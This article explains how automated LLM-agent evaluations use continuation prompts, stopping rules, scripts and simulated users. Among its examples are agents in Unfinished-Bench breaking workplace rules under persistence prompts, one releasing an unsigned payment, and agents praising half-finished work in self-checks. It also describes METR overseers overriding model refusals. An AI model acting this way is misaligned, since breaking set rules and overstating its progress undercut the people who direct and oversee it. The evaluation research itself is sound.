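# Continuation prompts and stopping rules in automated evaluations of LLM agents

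## How an evaluation runs when no person takes part

In an automated agent evaluation, a program gives an AI system a task, lets it work through many steps and scores the result, with no person taking part in the conversation. The US standards institute NIST describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can solve complex problems, such as debugging software, by using tools and responding to the results. Developers and independent evaluators use the scores to track what models can do and to inform decisions about using them.

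When no person takes part in an evaluation, a program sends the messages that a person would normally send. Often it sends the same fixed sentence each time, telling the agent to continue, until a stopping rule ends the run. Both the sentence and the rule can change the score, so the score may not reflect the model alone.

### The loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run code by itself, so developers describe a set of tools to it, such as a command line or a search engine, and train it to write requests for them in a fixed format. Such a request is called a tool call, and another program has to carry it out. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the manual for an open model from 2024, gives an example. A user asks for the solutions of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the model responds with a query for the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The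 surrounding program runs the query, adds the result (x = 4 and x = ±i√6) to the conversation and calls the model again on the full text. The model then writes an answer for the user.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and see their results. A plain model generates text for each prompt, while an agent also determines when to fetch outside information or act on it (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*). A turn is one response from the model, together with whatever the model receives back. The harness is the program that runs the agent, passes it messages and tool results, and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits this job between an agent harness, which enables the model to act, and an evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. Inspect,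 the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does both.

A typical run starts when the harness sends the model a description of the tools and a task, such as finding a hidden string on a Linux machine. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop can repeat for hundreds of turns. The minimal version of the loop in UK AISI's *Custom Agents* needs only a few lines of code, and it stops the first time the model replies without calling a tool.

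A run that never reaches such a reply ends when it uses up its budget, which is the number of turns, amount of time or number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the evaluator allows. Inspect can cap tokens, messages and clock time, and one of UK AISI's examples limits a web-research agent to about 500,000 tokens. Long runs may reach another limit first, because a model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. By default, Inspect's standard agent stops when the conversation fills that window.

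After the run, a scorer judges the work. The scorer may be a set of software tests, a second model with a grading sheet, or a person. A flight-booking agent can end by saying that it has booked the flight, which is a completion claim. But in Anthropic's definition, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A check of the database, made from outside the agent, is a verifier.

### The gap that a missing person leaves

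In ordinary use, a person reads the model's reply and writes the next message, and developers train chat models to take turns in this way. Llama 3.1 models, for example, end each output with one of two special markers. One signals that the surrounding program should run a tool call and return the result to the model. The other marks the end of the turn, when the model has finished responding to the user's message. Neither marker means that the task is done. A reply that solves the problem, one that asks a question and one that only announces a plan all end with the same end-of-turn marker. In one of the setups that Meta documents, a tool call also ends with this marker.

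Suppose an agent is asked to repair a broken program. It reports that it has found the fault and asks whether it should apply the fix. In an unattended run there is no user to answer "yes", so the harness can either end the run and score a program that is still broken, or send an automatic reply.

Newer models still do this. In 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offered developers wording to reduce clarifying questions and other ways of "handing back to the user". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for the company's current models, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It supplies a prompt to keep the model from ending its turn while an authorized step remains, with an exception for irreversible or destructive actions. A customer may want the model to pause before such an action, even though the same pause would ruin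 an unattended test.

Models sometimes pause without a good reason. They write that they will call a tool and then don't call it, or talk about submitting an answer without submitting one. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for Inspect's standard agent, describes this as usually an oversight that a prompt to continue will fix.

The harness can fill the user's turns in four ways. It can return only tool results, in which case the run ends at the agent's first reply without a tool call. It can follow a script, as *ProductWebBench* (2026) does for website building, where the requests are written in advance and a persona changes only their wording. It can send a fixed continuation prompt that tells the agent to go on. Or it can use a second language model as a simulated user that writes a new reply each turn, as in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*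 (2025), where a Gemini model held 960 five-turn dialogues with each model under test.

### Why evaluators leave people out

The most obvious reason to run an evaluation without a person is the labor it saves. A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators usually run each task several times. With a hundred tasks, five attempts at each and a hundred turns per attempt, someone would have to read 50,000 replies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose.

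Running an evaluation without a person also makes it easier to repeat. Anthropic lists full reproducibility among the advantages of testing without real users, along with speed and the fact that bad runs don't harm customers. "Full" is probably too strong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, reports that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice from the model's wording. But an automated harness can keep its own side of the conversation constant. Two people supervising two models would say different things to them, and a reader of the scores could not tell whether one model did better because it was a better model or because it got better help.

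Using the same prompts for every model has drawbacks. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring every model the same way but is less strict about using the same prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Agent evaluations are formally outside the guidance's scope, though it says many of its practices are expected to carry over. Even when continuation prompts are worded identically, agents can be treated differently, because an agent that never pauses never receives one, while an agent that pauses after every step may receive dozens.

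Evaluators want to attribute success to the model, but if an engineer answers the agent's questions during a run, part of the knowledge in the finished work is the engineer's. A continuation prompt that carries no information about the task seems to avoid this problem, which is much of its appeal. However, real users do answer questions, and Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

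### The 2023 autonomous-task evaluations

An early and unusually well-documented case shows how hard it was to run an evaluation without people taking part. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested how close agents were to gathering resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles without human help. The team at the evaluation group METR built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to extending the amount of text that an open model could handle, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

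The agents were supposed to work unaided. A human overseer nevertheless watched the runs and sometimes stepped in, usually for one of three reasons.

Overseers were there partly for safety. They checked any action that would affect the real world before it ran, and in rare cases they blocked it and made up a plausible result, for example by answering an email in place of its recipient. They approved every action during web browsing, but elsewhere they sometimes let several routine steps run without approving each one.

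Overseers also edited refusals so that runs could continue, because Kinniment and colleagues were testing the models' ability rather than their willingness. Both model families had been trained to decline unethical requests, and they declined parts of some tasks. The edits were formulaic and added no information about the task. In one run of more than a hundred actions, roughly 6% were refusals that an overseer overrode.

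All but one of the remaining interventions dealt with faulty tools. For example, an overseer scrolled a web page so that the agent's typing would register. In the exception, an overseer shut down a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

The scrolling fix and the CAPTCHA shutdown do not seem to have helped the agents, which failed the task in both cases. Overriding the refusals may have helped, because the team's rules ended a run when the agent gave up, so an unedited refusal would presumably have counted as a failure. Like a continuation prompt, the override kept the agent working when it would have stopped, but the overseers also rewrote the model's own words. This is defensible in a test of ability, but it means the results measure how the models perform when a person removes one kind of obstacle.

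In the transcripts of the Claude-based agent, the harness automatically follows tool output with the same question about what a good next action would be.

Kinniment and colleagues ended a run when the agent succeeded, when it returned an answer or deemed the task complete (even if it had done nothing), when it got stuck repeating itself, or when it gave up. Agents sometimes gave up quickly. One stopped looking for the login details of a telephone service after a single guess, and another abandoned its task after setbacks. These runs don't show whether a plain instruction to continue would have led the agents to succeed. Continuing didn't guarantee success either, since more than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop.

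Current software still lets a person intervene. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how an operator can attach to a running Inspect agent, interrupt it and send it messages. The harness records every intervention in the transcript, so readers can tell which runs were assisted.

### The typical design and its two errors

With the overseer gone, the harness needs a rule for every reply. A common design, in plain pseudocode, looks like this:

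```
send the task to the agent

while budget remains:
    get the agent's reply
    if the reply shows a final step or a completed self-check:
        stop the run
    else if the reply contains a tool call:
        run the tool and send back the result
    else:
        send the fixed continuation prompt

record why the run ended
score the work
```

A final step is whatever the evaluator has told the agent to do when it finishes. Inspect's standard agent calls a special submit tool, so the test for an ending comes before the branch for ordinary tool calls. In a self-check, the agent reviews its own work and reports the review in its output. Any other output that calls no tool, such as a question, a plan or a progress report, gets the fixed prompt.

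The first test inside the loop is the weak point because the harness has to infer the state of the work from the agent's reply. It usually does not inspect the work itself until the run is over, so it can mistake unfinished work for finished work, or the reverse.

A premature stop is a run that ends before the task's requirements are met although budget remains. The minimal loop without a continuation prompt is prone to premature stops because any reply without a tool call ends the run. Adding a self-check does not necessarily prevent them. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer would find it plainly mediocre. An agent can therefore approve its own work when half the task is unfinished, and the harness will accept the review without checking it.

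A false continuation occurs when the harness keeps a run going after the agent has completed the task. This happens when the agent signals completion in a form that the harness does not recognize, for example by writing the answer in prose instead of submitting it. UK AISI's default message allows for this case by including an instruction to proceed or, if the agent believes it has completed the task, to submit. At best, the mistake then adds one turn, but the agent may also take the prompt as a sign that something is missing and start changing correct work.

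Making it harder to end a run reduces premature stops but makes false continuations more likely, and making it easier has the opposite effect. Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which error occurred, because the task is marked as failed whether the agent stopped too early or spoiled a finished solution. To find out, they have to check the transcript and the recorded reason the run ended.

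## What a continuation prompt says and when it is sent

In a 2026 test of research agents, the model qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, although the harness allowed four hours. The task had six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing a finished report, and the model had completed the first. It summarized its hypothesis, wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn. Nobody was there to give an instruction, so the run ended with no result to grade and scored zero.

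Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this run as premature termination in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight model-harness pairings on 100 tasks drawn from published science, and an AI judge found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs. The category also includes agents that give up at the first technical difficulty, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in this group of labels than in others. The judge found it in 6 of 100 runs for claude-sonnet-5, 23 for qwen3.7-max and 44 for gpt-5-mini. But gpt-5-mini was the only model that ran in the Codex harness, so its figure may partly reflect the harness.

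The instructions in the failed run already required the agent to investigate the question end to end and write two files before stopping. A continuation prompt would therefore have added little information about the task and would mainly have given the agent another turn.

### The same stop under three policies

When no continuation prompt was sent, Fei and colleagues recorded a score of zero, with more than 99% of the time unused.

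If the harness had instead sent a neutral message telling the agent to continue if work remained and to submit if it did not, the agent would have had the instruction it asked for. The description of all six stages was still in the conversation, so the agent could have started the second, though it might well have stopped again after that. An agent that pauses after every stage needs five prompts to reach the sixth, and a harness that sends at most three would end the run after the fourth stage, before the agent writes its report. Fei and colleagues did not rerun the case with a prompt, so nobody knows whether the score would have risen.

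A message saying that the work was incomplete would have been true here. The harness could have checked this without understanding the science, because the agent had not written the results file that the scorer reads. The message would also have corrected the agent's apparent mistake of treating the end of a stage as a place to stop. But the same message would have been false if an agent had written both files and then ended with an ordinary closing remark. Checking for the results file would not fully solve this, because the task prompt tells agents to save a preliminary version as soon as they have a first result, so the file can exist while much of the work is missing.

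### What counts as a continuation prompt

A continuation prompt is a fixed message that the harness sends in the user's place during a run to tell the agent to go on. Unlike a simulated user's replies, its wording does not depend on the agent's questions or mistakes. An instruction to persist that the agent receives with the task is not a continuation prompt, because it arrives before the run starts.

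*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work that they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule, such as paying a claim that lacked a required signature. In one condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) and the first user message both told the agent to finish the work. The only continuation prompt was the message the harness sent when the agent stopped before finishing, which told it to "keep going until you have finished the requested task".

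Lee and colleagues sent the continuation prompt as a user message, since some models reject system messages once a conversation is under way. The agent may therefore think that the person who assigned the work is insisting on it or granting permission. For example, the agent in the previous section found a fault in a program and asked whether to apply the fix. If the next user message is an instruction to proceed, the agent can reasonably take it as a yes, even though nobody considered the question. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues began every continuation prompt with a line stating that it was automatic and did not come from the user, and they explained that line in the system prompt. A judge model later read a sample of 91 rule-breaking runs that had received such prompts and found that the agent had taken the prompt for permission in 4 of them.

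The shortest continuation prompt is probably "(continue)", which the harness sent after any reply without a tool call in the initial study of *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026). Later versions dropped the message. Their system prompt stated that no more user replies would come, and a reply without a tool call ended the run, so an agent that forgot this warning had no second chance.

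### What triggers the prompt

Inspect, the UK AISI software, sends its default message only when a reply contains no tool call. The message begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". If the evaluator switches off the submit tool, a reply without a tool call ends the run by default.

Evaluators can replace this behavior through a setting called on_continue. The simplest option is to supply different wording, which can include a placeholder for the name of the submit tool, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the reference manual for this part of Inspect, explains. An evaluator can also supply a function, which Inspect then calls on every pass through the loop, even when the agent is calling tools normally. What happens next depends on what the function returns:

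- If it returns True, the loop continues without a message.
- If it returns False, the run ends.
- If it returns text, Inspect adds the text to the conversation as a user message, whether or not the agent has just called a tool.
- If it returns a new agent state, Inspect puts this in place of the old one, so an evaluator can even change the conversation that the model sees next.

The text option makes it easy to send more prompts than intended. If the evaluator's function always returns "please continue", the harness sends a user message after every command. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators who want to prompt only stopped agents to check for tool calls in the function. Sending a message on every turn, regardless of whether the agent has stopped, is not necessarily a mistake. In the 2023 evaluations, the harness for the Claude-based agent routinely followed tool output with a question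 about the next action.

The open-source coding-agent platform OpenHands uses a slightly different trigger. According to OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, the platform runs any action it can execute, such as a shell command, and returns the result. For any other action, typically a message to the user, it calls a function, user_response_fn, which supplies the user's side of the conversation. A question, a progress report and a final answer all trigger the same function. The guide's example, from the platform's evaluation on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, replies with almost the same wording every time.

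Both of these triggers depend on the form of the agent's output. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a controller that also checks the agent's actions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex plays puzzle games from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Codex runs its own loop, and the controller steps in only when Codex returns control. If Codex has made at least one new move, the controller sends the usual continuation prompt. If it has made none, the controller adds a reminder to make meaningful moves, and it ends the run if Codex returns control again without moving. An agent therefore cannot prolong the run just by writing more text, although it could still do so by making pointless moves.

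A harness can also distinguish between reasons for a missing tool call. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a Linux desktop. They wrote one prompt for replies that finished without a tool call and another for replies that hit the 32,000-token output limit before reaching one. An agent that finishes its reply without a tool call has probably chosen to stop, while one that hits the limit was probably still reasoning, and nothing it had planned in that reply took effect.

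Lee and colleagues used the strictest trigger. Whenever the agent stopped, a verifier program checked whether the agent had fully met the task's goal, and the harness sent the prompt only if it had not.

### Ways out, and questions

A prompt to continue can leave a finished agent with nothing useful to do unless it also offers a way to end the run. Inspect's default prompt refers the agent to the submit tool. Agashe and colleagues tell the agent to reply with the single word DONE if it has completed the task and saved the results in the required place. The condition about saving is a useful reminder that reveals nothing about the solution. In the AutoResearch case, it would have drawn the agent's attention to the missing file.

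In their first prompt, Agashe and colleagues also tell the agent why it is receiving the prompt: "Your last reply called no tool, so the task would end here." Their system prompt tells the agent simply to exit when it is done, and the obvious way to do that is to write a closing message without a tool call. Agents that finish this way therefore receive the prompt too. This false continuation takes at least the one extra turn needed to write DONE.

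Exiting is more awkward in the OpenHands example, where an agent that believes it has solved the task should first send its answer as a message and then run an exit command. In the guide's workflow, a message to the user triggers the prompt, so an agent that follows the instructions one step at a time will be told to keep working after it has answered but before it has exited.

OpenHands also lets the agent give up, but the function adds this option only once the conversation contains at least two user messages. According to a comment in the code, the agent has by then tried to talk to the user three times. If the original task counts as a user message, though, the option appears one prompt earlier than that. The delay makes sense because an agent that could give up at the first difficulty might do so too readily, though without the option it might use up the rest of its budget on a task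 it cannot do. The agent uses the same exit command whether it gives up or succeeds, so an evaluator has to read what it wrote beforehand to tell which happened.

Every OpenHands prompt also includes the line "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". If the agent has just asked a question, this at least makes clear that it won't get an answer. Inspect's default prompt is less direct. It tells the agent to use its own judgement, and an agent that asks again gets the same message.

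Agashe and colleagues put their ban on questions in the system prompt, so the agent has it from the start. In some of their tasks, a simulated user holds facts that the agent needs. An agent that obeyed the ban would have to guess those facts, so for these tasks they replace the ban with instructions for asking one concise question. A general ban on questions is safe only if the agent can get everything it needs from the task description or find it out for itself.

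### How often, and with how much budget left

Agashe and colleagues send each of their two prompts at most three times per task, and Lee and colleagues allow six. UK AISI documents no separate cap for Inspect's default message, so an agent that keeps replying without a tool call continues to receive the message until it reaches one of the run's general limits.

A cap on the total number of prompts penalizes agents that work steadily but pause often. The agent that stops after each of six research stages would exhaust a cap of three even if it did good work in between. The ARC-AGI-3 controller avoids this by counting only consecutive returns without a move. A similar rule would let the research agent pause five times and still finish, but would quickly stop an agent that only talked.

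Any cap on continuation prompts is harder to set when an agent may need to wait for a job to finish. Fei and colleagues describe a second failed run by qwen3.7-max, in which the agent started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" The harness killed the job, and the agent again scored zero. A continuation prompt would have kept the run going, but a harness that replied instantly could have sent every prompt the cap allowed before the job finished. Lee and colleagues run their tasks on a simulated clock, on which a waiting command can skip up to four hours at once. They count waiting as stopping before the goal is met. This is reasonable in their tasks because the people who could approve the work never return, but waiting was the right thing to do in the forecasting run.

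None of the prompts quoted so far includes the remaining budget. Agashe and colleagues do give this information to a different agent, which builds software tools for the one that performs the tasks. About 15 minutes before the tool-building agent's two-hour limit, the harness sends it a message with the number of minutes left and a request to wrap up. The researchers used this reminder from the tenth of 25 rounds onward.

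That reminder is meant to get an agent to finish its work, but the same kind of information could encourage it to continue. If qwen3.7-max had been told that it had used one minute of its four hours, it would have had a good reason to keep going. The drawback for an evaluator is that the message then varies slightly between models. A slow model and a fast one that pause at the same point in the task would receive different numbers, and might make different decisions because of them.

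### Leaving the judgement to the agent, or giving a verdict

The prompts compare as follows.

| Prompt | When the harness sends it | Exit it offers | Cap | States that the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect default (UK AISI) | Reply without a tool call | Submit tool | None documented | No |
| SWE-Bench example (OpenHands) | Action that the platform cannot execute | Exit command, later also for giving up | Run's iteration limit | No |
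| Missing tool call (Agashe and colleagues) | Reply without a tool call | Reply DONE | Three | No |
| Output limit (Agashe and colleagues) | Reply cut off before any tool call | None | Three | Yes |
| Unmet goal (Lee and colleagues) | Agent stops and the goal check fails | None | Six | Not explicitly |

The prompt "Go on if you are unfinished" lets the agent decide whether its work is complete. If the agent has already misjudged this, it may repeat the mistake and submit. The prompt "You are not finished" overrides the agent's decision, which helps only if the harness has a more reliable way to check whether the work is complete.

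The prompt that Agashe and colleagues use after a cut-off reply contains the sentence "The task is NOT finished." The harness detects only that the reply hit the limit and contained no tool call, and does not check the desktop. The sentence is usually a good guess, because an agent that is still reasoning at length has normally not finished. But an agent could have saved the correct result several turns earlier and hit the limit while rechecking it. The prompt would then be wrong, and it gives the agent no way to report that it has finished. The agent would have to stop again without calling a tool to receive the other prompt, which includes the option to reply DONE.

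The arrival of a prompt can also convey a verdict that its wording leaves out. Suppose the agent knows the rule by which the harness sends prompts. Let U mean that the work is unfinished, F that it is finished, and m that a prompt arrives. By Bayes' rule,

P(U | m) / P(F | m) = [P(U) / P(F)] × [P(m | U) / P(m | F)].

If the harness prompts at every stop, m is equally likely whether or not the work is finished, so the last factor is 1 and the agent learns nothing about its work. Suppose instead that the harness checks the work first, always prompts when it is unfinished, and mistakenly prompts after 5% of finished runs. The factor is then 1 / 0.05 = 20. An agent that estimated a 30% chance that its work was unfinished should raise that to about 90% when the prompt arrives, even if the prompt is just the word "continue".

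The wording that Lee and colleagues use is fairly neutral, but their harness sends the prompt only after the goal check fails, so receiving it means that the goal is unmet. Their system prompt explains that the messages are automatic but doesn't mention the check, so the agent has to guess what they imply. In their tasks, an agent that obeys the rules cannot fully meet the goal, so the right response is still to stop and report. A verifier that checks only the goal can therefore push an agent to continue when it was right to stop. One agent correctly left a payment unmade because a signature was missing, but after the second prompt it released the money through an exception meant for a different situation.

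### Identical wording and unequal effects

A continuation prompt may help one model more than another, even if both receive the same wording equally often.

The meaning of a continuation prompt depends on what came before it. An instruction to proceed signals approval if the model has just proposed a plan, tells it to go on without an answer if it has asked a question, and casts doubt on its claim if it has said it is finished. The same prompt would therefore mostly signal approval to a model that habitually announces plans and doubt to one that habitually stops after finishing.

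Models also respond differently. Lee and colleagues gave 12 models the same continuation prompt with the same cap, along with the opening instructions to persist. When the rule was in an internal document, the prompt and instructions together raised the share of runs with a violation from 64.9% to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 5.7% to 14.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across all models, half of the additional violations came before the first continuation prompt, so these figures do not isolate the prompt's effect.

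The instructions also differed somewhat between models, because Hermes Agent, the harness that Lee and colleagues used, has default instructions about completing tasks that vary by model. Most models received two of them, Muse Glimmer 30B received one, and the gpt-oss models received an extra block telling them to keep going. Using the same continuation prompt for every model standardizes only part of the input if such defaults stay in place.

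Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the harness replied to each stop with only the line identifying the message as automatic, so the agent got another turn but no instruction to continue. Violations differed significantly from the condition without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the extra turn. This result concerns only rule-breaking. An extra turn might be enough for an agent like the one that stopped after 65 seconds, and an evaluator could test this by running the same control and measuring task success.

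## Scripts and simulated users as alternatives to a fixed prompt

Evaluators can replace a fixed prompt with a script or a simulated user so that the user's side of the conversation makes more sense. A simulated user is usually given a goal and a persona. The three methods differ in what stays the same for every model and what ends the conversation.

| | Same for every model | Differs between models | What ends the conversation |
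|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Wording of the prompt | How often the agent receives it | The harness, going by the agent's output or a limit |
| Script | Content and order of the user's messages | How well each message fits what the agent has just done | The last scripted message, or a failed check on the way |
| Simulated user | Goal, persona and the model that plays the user | Wording and content of the user's replies, and often their number | The simulated user, a separate detector or a preset rule |

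### Scripts and the moment to advance them

A script can fix both sides of the conversation, as in the predefined dialogues of API-Bank and ToolTalk, two early tests of tool use. As Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOOLSANDBOX*, such dialogues cannot show how an agent handles a conversation shaped by its own replies. If the script fixes only the user's side, the agent writes its own replies, but the user's next message may not fit them.

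Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in *Gaia2*, where agents run errands on a simulated smartphone. In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. In the next message, the user tells the agent to pass it on to the user's father as soon as it arrives. Annotators plan such messages in advance, assuming the agent will carry out the earlier errand correctly. If the agent has written to the wrong person, the user still tells it to wait for a password that it never requested.

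A turn in this benchmark ends when the agent sends the user a message. The harness can then run a verifier on the agent's actions and send the next scripted message only if they were correct, ending the run otherwise. It can also send the next message regardless of the agent's actions. Froger and colleagues consider the verified version more efficient because it wastes no time on runs that have already gone wrong. They use the unverified version on their test set, where they have no access to the reference actions that the verifier needs.

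Because a scenario counts as a success only if every turn passes, the choice affects the score less than it affects what an evaluator can learn from the transcript. With verification, the transcript stops at the first failed turn, while in the simpler version the conversation continues and shows whether the agent notices its mistake later. Both versions penalize an agent that sends a progress report halfway through the first errand, since this message closes the turn and the verifier will probably find actions missing. The verifier also makes mistakes. In a test on 450 hand-labeled runs, it rejected 5% of the correct ones, and in the verified version such an error ends a conversation that should have continued.

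A script can answer only the questions its writer expected. Froger and colleagues include a set of ambiguous tasks, such as adding a daily yoga session to a calendar and asking the user about any conflicts. The agent should do what is clear and report the rest, and the scenario then ends without a reply. This tests whether the agent notices a conflict, but not whether it can use the user's answer.

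### When the simulated user decides

A simulated user reads the conversation before it writes, so it can respond to what the agent has said. It can also end the conversation. The simulated user that Lu, Holleis and colleagues built with GPT-4o has a single tool, end_conversation, which it calls once it judges that the agent has completed the task or cannot complete it. The length of the run therefore depends on a second model's assessment of the agent's work.

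That opinion was often unreliable when the simulated user was given only its goal, because it couldn't tell whether a result was right. The simulated user made up information in 12.4% of 1,032 hand-annotated conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Lu, Holleis and colleagues then added example dialogues and a description of what the user knows and doesn't know, and the two rates fell to about 7.0% and 0.8%. The remaining errors, about 8% in total, were almost equally common with three different agents, so they argue that comparisons between agents should be unaffected. This is reasonable, but the same number of errors could still make some agents fail more tasks than others.

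*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers of a shopping agent and an education agent. The conversation ends when the simulated user takes a "terminate" action or runs out of turns. Its instructions forbid terminating before it has got what it wanted, so if the agent cannot help, the simulated user should in principle keep trying until its turns run out, whereas a person would probably leave much earlier.

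Models trained as assistants seem to be particularly bad at ending conversations when they simulate users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared when simulated users and real users ended conversations. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and falls when a simulator stops too early or too late. Out of 100, GPT-4o scored 1.4, and the best assistant prompted to act as a user scored 15.3. UserLM-8b, a small model they trained on about 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side, scored 63.5.

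Simulated users that continue a session too long can also make their realism harder to measure. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, designs and other products. The simulated users wrote more messages than the real ones. When the researchers cut the replays short, their lengths moved closer to those of real sessions and some realism scores went up, even though the simulated users had stopped before they had a proper chance to inspect the work.

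Extra turns can also change the agent's result. Like an extra continuation prompt, each turn gives the agent another chance to correct a mistake, and it may contain new information.

### Taking the decision away from the simulated user

The simplest alternative is a fixed number of turns. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses five. This suits a study that counts how often a behavior occurs, because every model produces the same number of messages (4,800 in this case) and so has the same number of opportunities to show the behavior. It would suit a task with a natural end, such as returning an order, less well. A slow agent might not finish within five turns, while a fast one might finish after two and spend the other three on unrelated conversation.

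A separate termination detector can end a dialogue when it seems finished. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) generate dialogues between a simulated client and a model that responds to it. After a set number of turns, another model starts checking the most recent messages for signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye. If it never finds any, the dialogue ends at 25 turns for each side. The minimum length reduces the risk of ending the dialogue when a client says thank you for the first answer but still has questions. But the detector only checks whether the conversation sounds finished, and a client may say goodbye because it has given up.

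*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a framework for testing a company's own chat agent. In one part of it, a model writes a random number of follow-up questions that ask for clarification, challenge an answer or change the subject. After the agent's first answer, the conversation continues with a probability of 0.7. This drops by 0.15 after each follow-up, to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, and the algorithm allows at most four follow-ups.

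The expected number of turns is the sum of the probabilities that each turn takes place. The first turn always does. The third, for example, requires the conversation to continue twice, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385. The full sum is

E = 1 + 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.55) + (0.7 × 0.55 × 0.40) + (0.7 × 0.55 × 0.40 × 0.25)

= 1 + 0.7 + 0.385 + 0.154 + 0.0385 ≈ 2.28.

Maiorano observed an average of 2.7 turns. The difference may come from an inconsistency in the description, where the text gives a range of two to four turns but the algorithm allows one to five. If every conversation had a second turn and none had a fifth, the average would be 2 + 0.55 + (0.55 × 0.40) = 2.77, which is closer to the observed 2.7.

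Under the algorithm as printed, 30% of conversations end after the agent's first answer. The rule does not depend on the agent's progress, so it is as likely to stop an agent one step from the end as one that has already finished. This does little harm here, because this part of the framework tests whether the agent keeps track of context over a few questions. An evaluator who used the rule to compare two models on longer tasks would need many runs, or the same random draws for both models.

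For simulated users with a definite goal, Maiorano instead sets a "patience" of two to eight turns, after which the user gives up. This is closer to how customers behave. It also penalizes asking questions, since an agent that asks three sensible ones uses turns that a guessing agent would save.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users can sound fairly human. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, crowdworkers rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, compared with 3.47 for the models it talked to. The rated dialogues included no real users for comparison.

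Lu, Shea and colleagues got more modest ratings for their simulated users. Two annotators rated human-likeness in 300 conversations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the averages ranged from 1.92 to 2.26. The simulators got information by navigating web pages, querying data directly, or both. In a separate test, four annotators read the user's side of 300 conversations, 75 of them with real customers, and guessed whether a person or a bot had written it. The simulator that used both methods was 18.7% more likely to pass for a person than the one that used only data queries.

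An automated judge rated the simulated users more favorably than the annotators did. For the education agent, it found them consistent with their goals at least 97.8% of the time. The annotators gave the same types of simulator between 2.16 and 2.38 out of 3 for goal consistency, where 2 means mostly consistent with minor lapses. The scales differ, but simulators with near-perfect automated scores can evidently still have lapses that people notice.

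A simulated user can make the agent's job too easy even if it sounds human. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all their details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as the user.

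Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. This set the average success rate with the simulated user at 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but the gap between simulated and human results at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

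Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, since an agent that fails five times will sometimes succeed on the sixth try even with the same simulated user. It is less clear that chance explains the differences between groups of participants. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the same simulated user represented some customers much better than others.

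The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

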